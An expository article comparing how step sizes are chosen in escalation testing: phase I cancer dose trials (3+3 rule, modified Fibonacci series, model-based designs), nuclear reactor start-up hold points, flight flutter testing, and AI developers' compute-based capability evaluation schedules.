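# Choosing step sizes in dose escalation, reactor start-up, flight test and AI scaling

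## What is decided when a step size is chosen

Stepwise escalation is a method for testing systems that may become dangerous as some quantity rises. Testers raise the quantity by a limited amount, hold it there, check how the system behaves, and decide whether to go on. The step size is how much they raise the quantity each time. Doctors use the method to look for tolerable doses of new drugs, power companies use it to bring new reactors up to full power, and flight-test teams use it to extend the range of speeds at which a new aircraft may fly. In 2023 and 2024 several AI developers adopted a version of it for training their most capable models.

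The cycle of raising, holding, checking and deciding looks similar across fields. In a conventional early trial of a cancer drug, as *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* describes it, three patients take the starting dose, and if none has a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose, the next three take the next dose up. At a new nuclear plant, the operator pauses the rise in power at selected levels. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), designated staff should evaluate and approve the test results before the rise resumes. A test pilot holds a steady speed while engineers make the structure vibrate and analyse the response before clearing the aircraft to fly faster. This practice became common in the 1950s, according to Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*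 (1995). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities each time its "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation an older training method would have needed to reach the same performance.

AI scaling differs from the other fields in when work pauses. Anthropic wanted training to continue while evaluators ran their tests, and promised to pause only if a test result was alarming and the matching safeguards were not ready, whereas a reactor operator waits for approval at every step.

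### The terms

The *escalation variable* is the quantity that testers raise, which is dose, reactor power, effective compute or, for aircraft, Mach number and dynamic pressure. Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound. Dynamic pressure is half the air density times the square of airspeed, and it sets the scale of the air loads. A *step* is the increase in the escalation variable between one check and the next. A *hold point* is a level at which testers stop raising the variable until someone has reviewed the results and approved the next step.

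The *limit* is the level beyond which harm is unacceptable. Testers mostly want to avoid finding the limit by crossing it, so they may design a test to give a warning at a *trigger level* below it. The distance between the two is the *buffer*. *Overshoot* is the amount by which the escalation variable passes the limit before anyone notices.

Suppose a machine becomes unacceptably dangerous at level 100 and its makers have a test that goes off at 80. The limit is 100, the trigger level is 80 and the buffer is 20. If the makers check the machine at 79 and next check it at 109, they have taken a step of 30 and overshot the limit by 9.

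A drug trial of the kind just described has hardly any buffer, because the alarm is the harm itself, in a small number of patients. The investigators are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, which *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* defines as the highest dose at which fewer than 33% of subjects have a dose-limiting side effect. They usually learn where it is by reaching or passing it, and then treat further patients at the same dose or a lower one. Anthropic instead aimed to stop short of the limit and never find out by experience where it was.

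### Unit, size and test

People who disagree about step size can easily confuse three separate choices: what unit testers use for the step, how big they make it, and what they do at the hold.

A change of unit can make the same step look large or small. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy similar to Anthropic's, includes a rough estimate that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model with only 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters. Some steps don't show up at all in a given unit. An article in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes a simulated test in which an F/A-18 fighter stayed at Mach 1.2 while descending into denser air, so the dynamic pressure, and with it the load on the structure, kept rising. A rule that limited only steps in Mach number would not have restricted that descent.

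AI developers met the same difficulty and responded by also scheduling tests at fixed time intervals. Anthropic promised tests every three months as well as after each rise in effective compute, to catch gains from better fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. Google planned a similar time interval. Strictly speaking, these policies had two escalation variables, effective compute and time.

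No step size makes up for a bad test at the hold. Kehoe reports a flight test from the 1950s in which the team was looking for flutter, a self-feeding vibration that can tear a structure apart. They first shook the tail with sharp movements of the rudder and found no flutter. Later they used small rockets to create the vibration and set off flutter 5 knots below a speed the aircraft had already passed, so the crew had been flying beyond the limit with a clean test result. Halving the steps would presumably have given them twice as many clean results from the rudder test. AI tests can fail in a similar way. Anthropic warned that a commercial model may refuse to help with a dangerous task because of its safety training even though it is able to help, so an evaluator who treats the refusal as inability scores the model as harmless.

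### Difference steps and ratio steps

Testers can define a step as a difference, adding the same amount each time, or as a ratio, multiplying by the same factor each time. Raising a variable from 10 to 80 takes seven steps if each adds 10, but only three if each doubles it (20, 40, 80). However, the last doubling adds 40, which is more than the first two add together.

Going from *a* to *b* takes (*b* − *a*)/*d* moves if each move adds *d*, and log(*b*/*a*)/log *r* moves if each multiplies by *r*. The two counts are of the same order over a short range but differ greatly over a long one. Going from 10 to 10,240, for example, takes 1,023 moves in steps of 10 but only ten doublings. This makes ratio steps attractive in practice when the escalation variable spans several orders of magnitude, as training compute does.

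Whether doubling is safe depends on how danger grows with the variable. If each doubling introduces about the same amount of new and possibly harmful behaviour, the exposure is spread evenly across the steps. If each added unit introduces the same amount, most of the exposure comes in the last doubling, which is also the step nearest the limit. The *Guidelines for preclinical and early phase clinical assessment of novel radiosensitisers*, which cover drugs that make tumours more vulnerable to radiation, describe doses of 100, 200 and 300 mg as appropriate for many such drugs, but state that 100, 200 and 400 mg "should be considered risky" where severe side effects could deprive a patient of the chance of controlling the tumour.

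Descriptions of mixed schemes can mislead. The same guidelines recommend, as a cautious option, the "modified Fibonacci" series common in cancer trials, on the ground that its increments become progressively smaller. The ratios between successive doses do shrink, but the number of milligrams added does not. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, collected typical ratios from published trials, and multiplying these out shows that the amount added at each step stays about level at first and then grows. Even a series with equal increments, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, has shrinking ratios, from 2 at the first step to about 1.14 at the last. A claim that steps "get smaller" near the limit therefore means little unless it specifies whether the steps are ratios or amounts added.

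### Why the step must not exceed the buffer

A trigger level helps only if testers check often enough to notice that they have reached it. In the worst case, they check just below the trigger level, see no alarm, and approve another full step. If that step is larger than the buffer between the trigger level and the limit, the test can pass the limit before the next check.

Write *T* for the trigger level and *L* for the limit. With difference steps of size *s*, the check after a near miss comes just below *T* + *s*, so testers can be sure of an alarm before they pass the limit only if

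*s* ≤ *L* − *T*.

With ratio steps of factor *r*, that check comes just below *r* × *T*, and the condition becomes

*r* ≤ *L*/*T*.

The two conditions are equivalent, since taking logarithms turns the second into the first. If the step is too large, the overshoot can approach *s* − (*L* − *T*) units, or a factor of *r* ÷ (*L*/*T*).

| Kind of step | Limit | Trigger level | Buffer | Step | Check that just misses | Next check | Outcome |
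|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 79 | 99 | alarm below the limit |
| Difference | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 79 | 109 | overshoot of 9 |
| Ratio | 120 | 20 | 6x | 4x | 19 | 76 | alarm below the limit |
| Ratio | 120 | 20 | 6x | 8x | 19 | 152 | overshoot of about 1.27x |

A team that breaks the rule will often stay within the limit anyway. If the checks fall at random relative to the trigger level, steps of 30 with a buffer of 20 take the testers past the limit one time in three. Otherwise, the alarm comes early enough and the procedure appears to work. A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the step was small enough.

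The inequality must also account for any rise in the escalation variable during testing, which uses up part of the buffer. Anthropic's policy paired a 4x step with a 6x buffer, explaining that this would let training continue safely during evaluations. In the worst case, a model reaches the next check at almost four times the trigger level, which leaves room for a further rise of about 1.5x before the limit. Google used the same inequality but stated no such margin. Its tests were meant to give warning when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. The company wanted to be confident that a model would trigger them before it came within 6x of that level, and 6x was also the planned step. A buffer equal to the step satisfies the inequality but leaves no room for training that continues during the tests.

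Instead of taking smaller steps, testers can satisfy the condition by lowering the trigger level, but they may then stop for systems that are still far from dangerous. Anthropic foresaw this and planned to write new evaluations if analysis showed that an alarm had come too early.

The inequality assumes that the test gives a warning when the system reaches the trigger level, which the rudder pulses in Kehoe's example would not have done. It also assumes that the limit stays fixed and that the step and the buffer are in the same unit. An AI evaluation measures what a model can do, but the developers stated the buffer in effective compute, so a figure such as 6x already includes an estimate of how fast the dangerous ability grows as effective compute rises.

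### Four kinds of reason for a step size

The inequality gives the largest allowable step once the buffer is known, but it doesn't give the buffer itself. In some fields, testers choose their steps without mentioning a buffer. They give four kinds of reasons for their choices.

*Convention.* Testers use the step sizes that earlier testers used. The clearest case is cancer trials that cite a modified Fibonacci series, although they may be copying a name more than a rule. Penel and Kramar found that the ratios between successive doses varied so much under this label that they advise against using it.

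*A known maximum.* The designers have already calculated how the system should behave up to a stated maximum, and the steps divide that range. The operator of a new reactor, for example, raises power in fixed fractions of the rated power, which is the full thermal power the licence allows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says start-up tests are meant partly to validate the analytical models and verify the assumptions behind the predictions, so at each hold the operator is largely checking whether the plant agrees with the calculation.

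*A measured trend.* The results so far determine how far the next step may go. Flight-test engineers plot damping (how quickly a vibration dies away) against airspeed and extend the line to the next planned speed. Kehoe calls this practice questionable because the real trend may not be a straight line. The *Tech Briefs* article presents the flutterometer, a tool that predicts from the current test point where flutter would begin. Engineers use the prediction to decide how large an increase they can safely consider next.

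*A buffer set by judgement.* Nobody has measured where the limit lies, so people choose a distance that seems prudent and fit the step to it. Anthropic's evaluation protocol explains why the buffer should be larger than the step, but it cites no measurement from which 4x or 6x could be derived. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after any increase of more than 2x in effective compute. It specified no buffer, so an outsider could not check the 2x step against the inequality.

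A single test programme can use more than one of these. For example, aircraft designers calculate flutter speeds before the first flight, and the flight-test team then compares the damping it measures with an earlier prediction.

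## Dose escalation and the modified Fibonacci series

A phase I cancer trial gives patients a new drug for the first time to find the highest dose they can tolerate. Doctors have traditionally assumed that a larger dose does more damage to both the tumour and the patient, so they go as high as the side effects allow. Rubinstein and Simon explain in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* that if the dose rises too fast, patients suffer excessive side effects, and if it rises too slowly, many get too little of the drug to have any hope of benefit. The patients usually have cancers that have progressed despite standard treatment, so they stand to lose from either mistake.

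Investigators derive the starting dose from animal tests. In the standard method, they find the dose that kills 10% of mice and give the first patients a tenth of it. They measure both doses in milligrams per square metre of body surface, because toxic doses differ less between species on that scale than per kilogram. They also test a second species, usually the dog in the United States. If a third of the dose that kills 10% of beagles is lower than the starting dose derived from mice, they start there instead. In one review of some 90 drugs, mouse data alone could not safely predict the dose people would tolerate for about a fifth of the drugs, which is why the second species is needed.

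The full mouse dose is a rough forecast of the maximum tolerated dose in people. If the forecast is right, a trial that starts at a tenth of the mouse dose starts at a tenth of the human maximum.

Before the trial begins, the investigators list the side effects that will count as dose-limiting toxicities, usually those of grade 3 or above on a scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal). Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009) point out in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* that "maximum tolerated dose" has two meanings. In US trials, it means the highest acceptable dose. In Europe and Japan, it means the lowest dose at which 33% or more of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity. The two conventions lead to much the same recommended dose, because European and Japanese investigators use the next dose level down in later trials.

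### The 3+3 rule

Most trials use the 3+3 rule to decide when to raise the dose. The investigators fix the dose levels in advance, treat three patients at the lowest one and wait for the results of the first course of treatment. They then act as follows.

| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Next move |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Treat three new patients at the next dose up |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more patients at the same dose |
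| 1 of 6 | Treat three new patients at the next dose up |
| 2 or more, out of 3 or 6 | Stop raising the dose and bring the level below up to six patients |

The level below becomes the maximum tolerated dose if at most one of its six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. Otherwise the investigators go down another level.

The rule requires no assumption about how quickly toxicity rises with dose, but each decision uses data from three or six people. Rubinstein and Simon calculate how often a trial would stop at a dose with a given true rate of dose-limiting toxicity. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives the chance that the trial continues to a higher dose.

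| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that the trial goes to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% |

At a dose that would seriously harm half of all patients, the trial still has about one chance in six of going higher. Testing three patients is therefore not as reliable a check as the rule linking step to buffer requires. Successive checks help, since a trial that passes one toxic dose must also pass the next to keep escalating. But the procedure still locates the limit imprecisely. Rubinstein and Simon report simulations in which the chosen dose had a true toxicity rate of roughly 10% to 45% in 85% to 90% of cases.

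In *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials*, Braun (2014) describes a hypothetical trial of three doses in which the rule selects the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the true toxicity rate extend up to 64% at the selected dose and down to 9% at the dose the investigators would reject as too toxic. The data therefore give no good evidence that the two doses differ in toxicity.

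### The series and its origin

The 3+3 rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much. Investigators have most often used the modified Fibonacci series to set the size of each step. In its usual form, the second dose is 100% higher than the first, the third is 67% higher than the second, and later increases are 50%, 40% and then 33% for every further step. From a starting dose of 10 mg, the next doses are 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. The dose reaches 9.3 times the starting dose after five steps and 12.4 times after six, so a trial would need five or six steps to reach the tolerated dose if the mouse forecast were exact.

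In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The ratio between neighbours soon settles near 1.618, so a trial that followed the sequence would keep raising the dose by about 62% at each step. Starting from 10 mg, it would reach 2,330 mg at the twelfth level, while the modified series would reach about 520 mg.

The first six doses of the modified series are in the proportions 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28. These are triangular numbers (3 is 1 + 2, 6 is 1 + 2 + 3, and so on), and the series has little to do with Fibonacci. Across these six doses, each increase is larger than the one before it by a third of the starting dose.

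Rubinstein and Simon credit the series to Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute. However, Schneiderman's *Mouse to Man* (1967) describes a different scheme and does not include the percentages. He wanted an alternative to an earlier proposal to increase the dose from a starting level *d* to *d* + Δ, then *d* + 2Δ, *d* + 4Δ and *d* + 8Δ. Many physicians felt that these growing steps carried too much risk of jumping to a very toxic dose.

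Schneiderman borrowed his alternative from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had developed it for another purpose. The investigators choose a lowest dose, a highest possible dose and the number of steps between them. They set the increases between doses by a Fibonacci series in reverse order, so that the increases get smaller as the dose rises. With five steps, the increases can be in the ratio 5:3:2:1:1. The table applies this method to the dose range that the modified series covers in five steps.

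| Scheme | Doses in mg | Amounts added in mg |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Fibonacci series | 10, 20, 33, 50, 70, 93 | 10, 13, 17, 20, 23 |
| Genuine Fibonacci sequence | 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 130 | 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 |
| Schneiderman's reversed spacing, 10 to 93 mg | 10, 45, 66, 79, 86, 93 | 35, 21, 14, 7, 7 |

In Schneiderman's version, the increases shrink sharply towards a stated maximum, but the first one takes the dose to more than four times its starting level. The later series has no stated maximum, and its increases level off at 33% regardless of where the limit is.

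Schneiderman's reason was a general preference for caution. He offered no data, and he had not seen the method in any published account of preliminary dose finding. He also listed problems that he could not solve. If patients reach the highest planned dose without toxicity, the investigators need a new series, and its first step will almost always be larger than the last step of the old one. He asked how anyone could justify that larger step in a programme dedicated to "creeping up". He also knew of no guide to the right number of steps.

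Rubinstein and Simon give a more specific reason for large early steps: they should be safe because the first levels should lie far below the maximum tolerated dose. This makes the step size depend on the animal forecast of that limit, which can be too low or too high. People tolerate about five times as much doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, as the mouse dose would suggest. A trial starting at a tenth of the mouse dose would therefore begin at one-fiftieth of the limit and need 11 steps of the series to reach it. A forecast that is too high is the dangerous error. If the true limit is only 1.5 times the starting dose, the first doubling exceeds it. The series has its largest ratio at the start, when investigators know least about how people react to the drug.

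Even with a reliable forecast, this argument supports only some falling series of percentages, not the specific values 100, 67, 50, 40 and 33. Simon and colleagues used equal dose steps of 40% when they compared trial designs. Rubinstein and Simon explain the choice by saying that "there is not real justification for the standard Fibonacci approach".

### What trials did under that name

Penel and Kramar started from 327 phase I trials published in five cancer journals between 1997 and 2008, and kept only the trials of a single drug. Their counts of modified Fibonacci trials don't agree. The abstract gives 81 out of 198, or 41%. The results section gives 92 out of 197 and one table gives 92 out of 198, while the table of doses covers 81. Perhaps 11 of the 92 reports did not list their doses fully enough for analysis, but Penel and Kramar do not say so. The share is therefore between 41% and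 47%.

According to the abstract, the ratios between successive doses ranged from 0.80 to 2.08. A ratio below 1 is a dose reduction, which Penel and Kramar counted as a step and found in only two trials. The median ratio was 2.00 for the first step, 1.50 for the second and 1.33 for each of the next four, so dose increases in a typical trial shrank sooner than in the textbook series. In 13 of the 81 trials, at least one increase was far larger than the corresponding step in the series.

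The real spread was probably wider than the abstract suggests. The table of doses lists a second dose ten times the first. The highest doses at levels eight to twelve are 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 times the starting dose, which matches doubling at every step. These extremes may not be reliable, because the table contains errors (at the third level, the mean dose exceeds the maximum).

Later investigators have continued to use the term loosely. *Phase I study to evaluate the maximum tolerated dose*, a protocol approved in 2020, describes daily doses of 2,400, 3,600 and 4,800 mg as a modified Fibonacci sequence. The ratios between successive doses are 1.5 and 1.33, but each step adds the same 1,200 mg.

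Penel and Kramar suggest that the series is popular because it is one of the oldest methods, is easy for patients and ethics committees to understand, looks cautious, and requires little statistical work. None of these reasons concerns the drug under test. Penel and Kramar also mention that some authors think the series suits drugs whose toxicity rises steeply with dose in animals. The steepness of that rise is a property of the drug, and investigators could use it to work out a step.

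### Steps that follow the steepness of the curve

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers early trials of new medicines, including the first in people, states that dose increments should take into account how steeply toxicity or drug effect rises with dose, and how uncertain the estimates of that relationship are. Investigators first estimate the relationship from laboratory and animal studies, then revise the estimate as results arrive from earlier groups of patients. The protocol (the trial's written plan) should state the largest fold increase in dose allowed between one group and the next.

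Suppose 5% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose. If the dose-toxicity curve is shallow, so that doubling the dose doubles the odds of toxicity, the next doubling raises the rate to about 10%. If the curve is steep, so that doubling the dose multiplies the odds by 32, the next doubling raises the rate to 63%, while a 33% increase in dose raises it to only 18%. A trial with three patients per dose will probably see no toxicity at the 5% level on either curve, so the results up to that point give investigators little evidence of which curve applies. They have to rely on animal data or on milder side effects that appear earlier.

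The agency's two further considerations are whether doctors can reliably detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible, and whether the amount of drug in the body rises faster than the dose. The latter can happen when the body's capacity to clear the drug is saturated. Evenly spaced doses then produce increasingly large steps in exposure, so the agency advises smaller increments, particularly later in the escalation. It gives no numbers for any of this, so two careful teams with the same data could choose different steps and both comply.

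Schneiderman had made a similar request in 1967, though for the starting dose. He observed that fractions such as a tenth or a third of the animal dose came from personal experience, and that any such fraction implied an assumption about the slope of the curve. He wanted investigators to state that assumption so they could change the fraction for a drug with a different slope.

Collins and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute also tried to base step sizes on measurement. They found that the toxicity of many cancer drugs depended less on the dose than on total exposure, the concentration of drug in the blood added up over time. They proposed measuring exposure in the first patients and comparing it with the exposure in mice at the 10% lethal dose. Under one version of their rule, investigators doubled the dose until patients reached 40% of the mouse exposure, then switched to the Fibonacci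 series, so they kept doubling only while measured exposure was well below the expected limit.

The method worked only if mice and people responded alike to the same exposure. In a trial of the drug I-Dox, patients' bodies converted it into a second toxic substance that mice did not produce, and this substance reached ten times the concentration of the drug. The investigators had to count the two together before they could use the method. According to Rubinstein and Simon, the method has largely fallen out of use, mainly because trial teams disliked having to measure blood levels during the trial.

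### Choosing the next dose with a model

In a model-based trial, the investigators use all the results so far to estimate the toxicity curve, then use that estimate to pick the next dose. The oldest such design is the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990. The investigators first choose a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity, often between 20% and 30%, and make an initial estimate of the rate at each dose level. A simple model connects these estimates, so that evidence about one dose changes the estimates for every dose.

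One version described by Rubinstein and Simon gives the probability of toxicity at level *i* as

*p*ᵢ = exp(3 + α*x*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(3 + α*x*ᵢ)).

The *x*ᵢ are fixed so that the formula reproduces the investigators' guesses when α is 1, and the trial results change only α. Suppose the guesses for the first four levels are 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and the target is 20%. With α at 1, the third level matches the target. If patients do better than expected and the estimate of α rises to 1.2, the predicted rate falls to 9% at the third level and 21% at the fourth, so the fourth becomes the best choice. If they do worse and α falls to 0.8, the predicted rate rises to 38% at the third level and 24% at the second, so the next patient gets the second level.

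This calculation does not directly use the size of the step in milligrams. Braun notes that most designs of this type do not use the clinical values of the doses. The model treats a move from 100 to 200 mg the same as a move from 100 to 500 mg if the investigators assign the same guess to the higher dose.

The original method also did not start at a low dose and work up. O'Quigley and colleagues wanted to give every patient, including the first, the dose that the model currently estimated to be the maximum tolerated one. When the first patient is treated, the model contains little except the investigators' guesses. In the version above, a dose with an expected toxicity rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of a true rate above 75%. In simulations by Korn and colleagues, the method gave patients doses above the tolerated level considerably more often than the standard design did, and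 sometimes those doses were two or more levels too high.

To restore limits on escalation, Goodman and colleagues suggested starting at the usual low dose and rising by no more than one level at a time. In their simulations, this removed the extra risk and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But they gave no advice on how far apart the levels should be, so a team could apply their rule to modified Fibonacci doses and return to the old step sizes.

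Babb and colleagues changed how the dose is chosen, in a design called escalation with overdose control. A dose equal to the model's central estimate of the limit has about an even chance of being too high, so they instead chose the dose with a 25% chance of exceeding the limit. When the estimate is uncertain, that dose lies well below the central estimate, and the gap narrows as data accumulate. A fixed list of percentages does not adjust to how much the investigators know.

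Even so, Penel and Kramar report that investigators using overdose control may still cap each rise at a doubling. Le Tourneau and colleagues explain such restrictions as a safeguard against overshoot. The model can be wrong in ways its own probabilities do not reflect, especially early in the trial, when patients have received only low doses and the upper part of the curve rests almost entirely on assumptions. A cap limits the damage from such errors, although the factor of two is a round number that does not come from the model.

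### Late toxicity and the observation window

With all these methods, investigators must decide how long to watch patients before treating the next group. In the standard design, they watch for the first course of treatment. Harm that appears later does not affect the decision to raise the dose, and by then patients may already be taking a higher one. Suppose a trial moves from 50 mg to 70 mg and then to 93 mg before a delayed side effect of the 50 mg dose appears. Patients are now taking almost 1.9 times the harmful dose, although no single step was larger than 40%.

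In January 2016 a healthy volunteer who had taken an experimental drug for five days went into hospital with neurological symptoms and died a week later. Five other volunteers on the same dose also needed hospital care. The case led the European Medicines Agency to revise its guideline. The revised version recommends that one person in each new group normally receives the drug before the others. How long the others wait depends on how long the drug and its effects last in the body and on how much is uncertain. Investigators should also review the data from all earlier groups before each dose increase. The agency gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data per person before the dose is increased, in which a serious event occurs on day seven, after the decision to increase it.

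In a more basic departure from cancer practice, the agency considers it inappropriate to search for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers and expects the protocol to set a maximum exposure in advance. Investigators can therefore end such a trial without finding the maximum tolerated dose.

It is hard to say how common delayed harm is in cancer trials. Simon and colleagues fitted a model to 20 phase I trials and found evidence in only three that toxicity built up over repeated courses. But Le Tourneau and colleagues warn that phase I trials generally capture delayed and cumulative effects poorly, because patients with advanced cancer often do not stay in them for long. Short follow-up may therefore partly explain the low count.

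Waiting for complete results would solve the problem but can hold up a trial for months. The time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method instead gives partial weight to patients still under observation. If the observation window is eight weeks, a patient who has gone four weeks without a dose-limiting toxicity counts as half a patient without one. Braun explains that this weighting assumes toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If most of them occur in the last two weeks, four weeks without one are almost no evidence of safety, and the investigators can raise the dose too quickly. Later versions adjust the weights to the timing of the toxicities seen so far, or stop recruitment when the risk of overdosing future patients gets too high.

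Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) found 141 published trials that used designs of this general kind, which allow for patients with incomplete follow-up. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* (2025) reports one such trial in kidney cancer. Its investigators set a nine-week window, a target toxicity rate of 30% and initial groups of three patients. They used partial results from patients still under observation to help choose the next dose.

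### Practice since 2020

The 3+3 rule is still the usual choice. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, reviewed 256 trials published between 2020 and 2022 and found the rule in about 74% of them, down from 88% in an earlier review. Model-based designs had risen to about 10%, from 1.6% of the trials in a review covering 1991 to 2006. About half of the 2020–2022 trials that raised the dose never reached a maximum tolerated dose. The survey counted rules for moving between doses but did not measure the spacing of the doses, so we cannot tell from it how many 3+3 trials also used the modified Fibonacci series.

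More recent papers report a similar pattern. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (2025) still calls designs such as 3+3 the mainstream and attributes this to their simplicity. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (2026) finds that model-based designs have a large methodological literature but limited use in practice.

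US regulators have meanwhile become more open to the alternatives. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is draft guidance on methods that combine prior information with trial results. Its examples include choosing doses in cancer trials, according to Goodwin's *FDA issues guidance on modernizing statistical methods for clinical trials* (2026). Healthcare Economist (2026) lists the continual reassessment method, overdose control and "model-assisted" designs among those the guidance covers. In a model-assisted design, statisticians use a model to prepare a table of decisions before the trial starts, and doctors then follow the table much as they would the 3+3 rule.

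Through Project Optimus, the FDA is also changing the aim of these trials by asking companies to justify their chosen cancer drug dose with broader evidence instead of simply adopting the highest tolerable one. *BE-BOIN* (2026) presents a design suited to that aim. Once a dose appears safe and shows some activity against the cancer, investigators can treat more patients at that dose while others receive higher ones. They use the combined results to decide what to do next. The step size stays the same, but more patients remain under observation at doses the trial has already passed, where late toxicity may still appear.

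## Reactor hold points at fractions of rated power

The operator of a new reactor knows its rated power before loading fuel, but harm does not begin at exactly that level. The limits that protect the fuel apply to quantities such as the heat released per metre of fuel rod, and the designers choose a rated power that should keep those quantities within the limits. Start-up tests check their calculations.

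In its start-up guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises operators not to run any test or put the plant into any state outside the range covered by the accident analysis. Investigators in a phase I trial could not follow such a rule, because nobody can calculate beforehand what a new drug will do at the next dose.

### From fuel loading to full power

Start-up begins with workers loading fuel into the core while instruments continuously count neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction. Engineers predict how each addition should change the count and decide in advance what to do if it changes differently. The guide recommends a loading order in which each new fuel element contributes less to the chain reaction as the core fills.

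The next stage is first criticality. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself, with each fission leading on average to one more. Operators reach this point by withdrawing control rods or diluting the boron in the cooling water, since both the rods and the boron absorb neutrons. Under the guide, the neutron level should take at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, which limits growth to about sevenfold per minute. Operators also set the automatic shutdown to trigger at its lowest setting, roughly 5% to 20% of full power.

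A critical reactor may produce almost no heat, so low-power tests come next, normally below 5% of rated power. Operators measure how the chain reaction responds to temperature and to the control rods. They confirm by analysis that the rods could shut the reactor down even if the most effective one stuck outside the core. The reactor now also supplies enough heat to test steam-driven equipment that operators could not fully test before.

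In the last stage, power ascension, operators raise power in steps and do the major tests at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of rated power. The guide recommends ordering the start-up tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

### Where the quarters come from

For pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling in bulk, the guide recommends hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% of rated power as a minimum. In a boiling-water reactor, the operator can raise power by withdrawing control rods or by pumping more water through the core, so the same power can occur at different flow rates. For these reactors, the guide recommends holds at "appropriate" combinations of power and flow but does not list them.

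The guide gives no reason for using quarters, either where it sets the hold points or in Appendix A, section 5, which covers the power-ascension tests. That section lists 45 kinds of check, many with a suggested power level. Operators compare the core's behaviour with the design at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They simulate a loss of the generator and outside power at 10% to 20%, test the loss of feedwater heating at 50% and 90%, and trip the turbine at 100%. If the list gives no level, they should use the lowest practical one. Since some tests take place at other levels, the quarters may just be a convenient way to group them.

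Raising a reactor from 25% to 50%, 75% and then 100% of rated power multiplies its power by 2, 1.5 and 1.33. Penel and Kramar report the same median ratios for the first three dose increases in cancer trials. The same ratios can therefore result from searching cautiously for an unknown limit or from dividing a known range into equal steps.

The reactor has a safeguard that the drug trial lacks. Under the guide, operators reset the automatic shutdown before each rise so that it triggers at no more than 20% above the next power level. For a rise from 50% to 75% of rated power, the reactor would shut down at 90% or lower, assuming the 20% means a fifth of the new level. This protects against excess power during the rise, so operators use the hold mainly to look for problems that a power reading would miss, such as heat concentrated in one part of the core.

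They must also check that the fuel would survive if power rose to the shutdown setting. The guide asks them to extrapolate two measurements to that point: the highest heat output per unit length of fuel rod, and the margin before a layer of steam forms on the rods and stops water from cooling them properly.

Suppose the hottest stretch of fuel gives off 24 kilowatts per metre at 50% power, and its limit is 42. If heat output rises in proportion to power, it will reach 36 at the next hold, at 75% power, which is within the limit. But it would reach 43 at 90% power, where the reactor is set to shut down. The operator would have to resolve the problem or lower the shutdown setting before going on.

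The guide also calls for operators to compare start-up test results with predictions based on realistic values and the plant's actual condition. Safety analysts often use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to calculate the consequences of an accident. Comparing test results with a pessimistic prediction could hide an error in the designers' model, because the plant could easily do better than the prediction while still behaving differently from the model.

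This approach is only as reliable as the knowledge behind the prediction. The guide lets operators replace some tests with results from plants of essentially identical design. For a prototype used to prove a new design, the NRC may impose extra requirements on the site, safety features or operating conditions during the test period, because rules developed for familiar reactors may not be enough.

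The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued the guide in 1973. Revision 4, from 2013, is still the latest listed on the NRC's web page *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, which was updated in February 2026. In a 2023 review, the NRC decided to revise the guide to merge it with related documents and update its references to international standards, and planned to publish a draft by mid-2024. The reviewers found no issues with the technical content, so the decision was not a response to any known failure of the quarter-power hold points.

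### Permission to raise power

NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), also known as inspection procedure 72600, tells inspectors what to check before a pressurized-water reactor leaves its 25% hold. The plant operator authorises the rise, and the inspector reviews the evaluation behind that decision. The inspector checks that the operator has

- completed all the tests for that level;
- evaluated and resolved every anomaly;
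- put in place the operating requirements that apply at the next level;
- surveyed the core and plant, including the distribution of neutrons, the heat balance and any leaks;
- extrapolated the results so far, compared them with the predicted performance, and judged it "reasonable and prudent" to continue to at least the next level.

These conditions are stricter than the 3+3 rule in one respect. Investigators using that rule may raise the dose without having predicted anything about their patients, but a reactor operator must explain unexpected results before raising power, even if they are harmless. Such results suggest that the model behind the predictions may be wrong, and the operator relies on the same model to judge the next step.

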